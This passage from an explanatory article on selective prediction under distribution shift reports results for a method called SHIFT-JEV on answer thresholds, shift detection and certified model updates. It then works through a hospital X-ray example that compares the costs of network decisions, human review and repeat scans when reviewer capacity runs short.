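| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33% | 5.2% | 4 | 60% | 6.2% | 6 |
| Answer if the conformal set has one option | 54% | 24.5% | 14 | 74% | 12.1% | 9 |

The learned score helped, but adjusting the threshold to how unfamiliar the input was made little difference. Conformal sets did badly partly because 90% coverage across all sets doesn't mean that 90% of one-option sets are right. Suppose half of the sets contain every option and the other half contain only one. If the one-option sets are right 80% of the time, overall coverage is 90%, but a system that answers only when the set has one option gets 20% of its answers wrong.

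SHIFT-JEV never exceeded its 5% target, but only because it answered almost nothing. In most runs, no threshold could be certified from the calibration data.

SHIFT-JEV also monitors the stream of answers by comparing the frequencies of predicted labels with their usual values. This test detected 95% to 99% of complete changes in class frequency, while detectors based on confidence or features almost always missed them. After an alarm, the system switches to the stricter threshold. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, this reduced the share of streams with more than 10% errors from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the large one. On CLINC150, a set of customer requests, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the small model, even though the model answered fewer questions. A stricter threshold therefore can't replace labels from the new conditions.

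### Updating after each shift

Saeed and colleagues then provided labeled data after each of four stages: banking requests, a control stage with no shift, financial news and CLINC150. Each stage had 300 examples for training and 260 for checks. SHIFT-JEV trains on the new examples and some old ones. It keeps the update only if accuracy improves significantly on 80 held-out examples and falls by at most 5 percentage points on earlier tasks.

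With SHIFT-JEV, the small model's final accuracy averaged 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five other update methods. Most of the gain came from the training method, since removing the old examples reduced accuracy by 4.8 points, while accepting every update reduced it by only 1.2. With the large model, SHIFT-JEV reached 79.9%, slightly below the other methods' 80.3% to 81.2%. It rejected the financial-news update in all three runs because 80 examples were too few to confirm a gain of 2.5 to 7.5 points.

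Higher accuracy didn't always allow the system to answer more questions. On banking requests, the small model's accuracy rose from about 19% to 55%, but after certification on 160 new examples the system still abstained every time. On CLINC150, it answered 44.5% of questions with a 4.5% error rate. On financial news, it answered only about five of 400 questions and got two wrong. On the original tasks, its error rate was 11.6%, above the 10% target. A few hundred labels can therefore improve a model considerably but still be too few to certify when it should act.

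### When reviewers run out of time

Simeone suggests treating deferral as an action with its own utility, either a fixed penalty or the result of the final decision. The second option includes the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the staff time for a review counts as a loss of 5, a mistake counts as a loss of 100, and reviewers are wrong 4% of the time. The expected loss from deferral is then 5 + 0.04 × 100 = 9, so the hospital should defer whenever the network's probability of error is above 9%.

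Suppose the network reads 1,000 X-rays a day, and reviewers can handle 150. On a normal day, 900 X-rays have a 2% chance of an error and 100 have a 25% chance. The reviewers take those 100. The expected loss is 2 for each X-ray left to the network and 9 for each one reviewed, so the total is 900 × 2 + 100 × 9 = 2,700.

After the hospital installs a new scanner, only 500 X-rays a day have a 2% chance of an error. Another 300 have a 15% chance, and 200 have a 40% chance. The old rule sends both riskier groups, 500 X-rays in total, to the reviewers, so a backlog grows by 350 a day and makes each deferral more harmful, as in the earlier example of driverless cars.

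The hospital can also repeat an X-ray on the old scanner. Repeating it has a loss of 20 and always gives the right answer. The table compares the hospital's options for one day's patients, assuming there is no backlog at the start of the day.

| Option | Total loss |
|---|---|
| The network decides every case | 13,500 |
| Reviewers take 150 risky cases in order of arrival, and the network decides the rest | 11,100 |
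| Reviewers take 150 very risky cases, and the network decides the rest | 8,850 |
| Reviewers take 150 very risky cases, the hospital repeats the other 50, and the network decides the rest | 7,850 |
| The hospital finds enough reviewers for all 500 risky cases | 5,500 |

The table also shows how much extra staff time is worth. For the first 50 additional cases, a review replaces a repeat X-ray and saves 20 − 9 = 11 units. For the other 300, it replaces a decision by the network and saves 15 − 9 = 6 units. The hospital should therefore pay up to an extra 11 units per case for the first 50 reviews and up to an extra 6 for the rest.

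Reviewers shouldn't always take the cases on which the network is least reliable. If reviewers are wrong about 12% of the very risky X-rays, reviewing one has an expected loss of 17, only 3 less than repeating it. Reviewing a moderately risky X-ray still reduces the expected loss by 6, so reviewers should take those first, and the hospital should repeat all the very risky ones.

These choices assume that the hospital can still tell the two risky groups apart. If the shift has disrupted the network's ranking, the hospital can only use the average error probability of 25% for each risky case, so repeating a case is better than leaving it to the network. Reviewing 150 cases at random and repeating the other 350 gives a total loss of 9,350.

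If the new scanner makes the network overconfident, none of these cases reach the reviewers. The loss is 13,500 a day, but the hospital sees no backlog that would alert it to the problem. The reviewers could use their free time to check 50 randomly chosen decisions a day. They would find about seven errors, compared with about one at the normal error rate of 2%.
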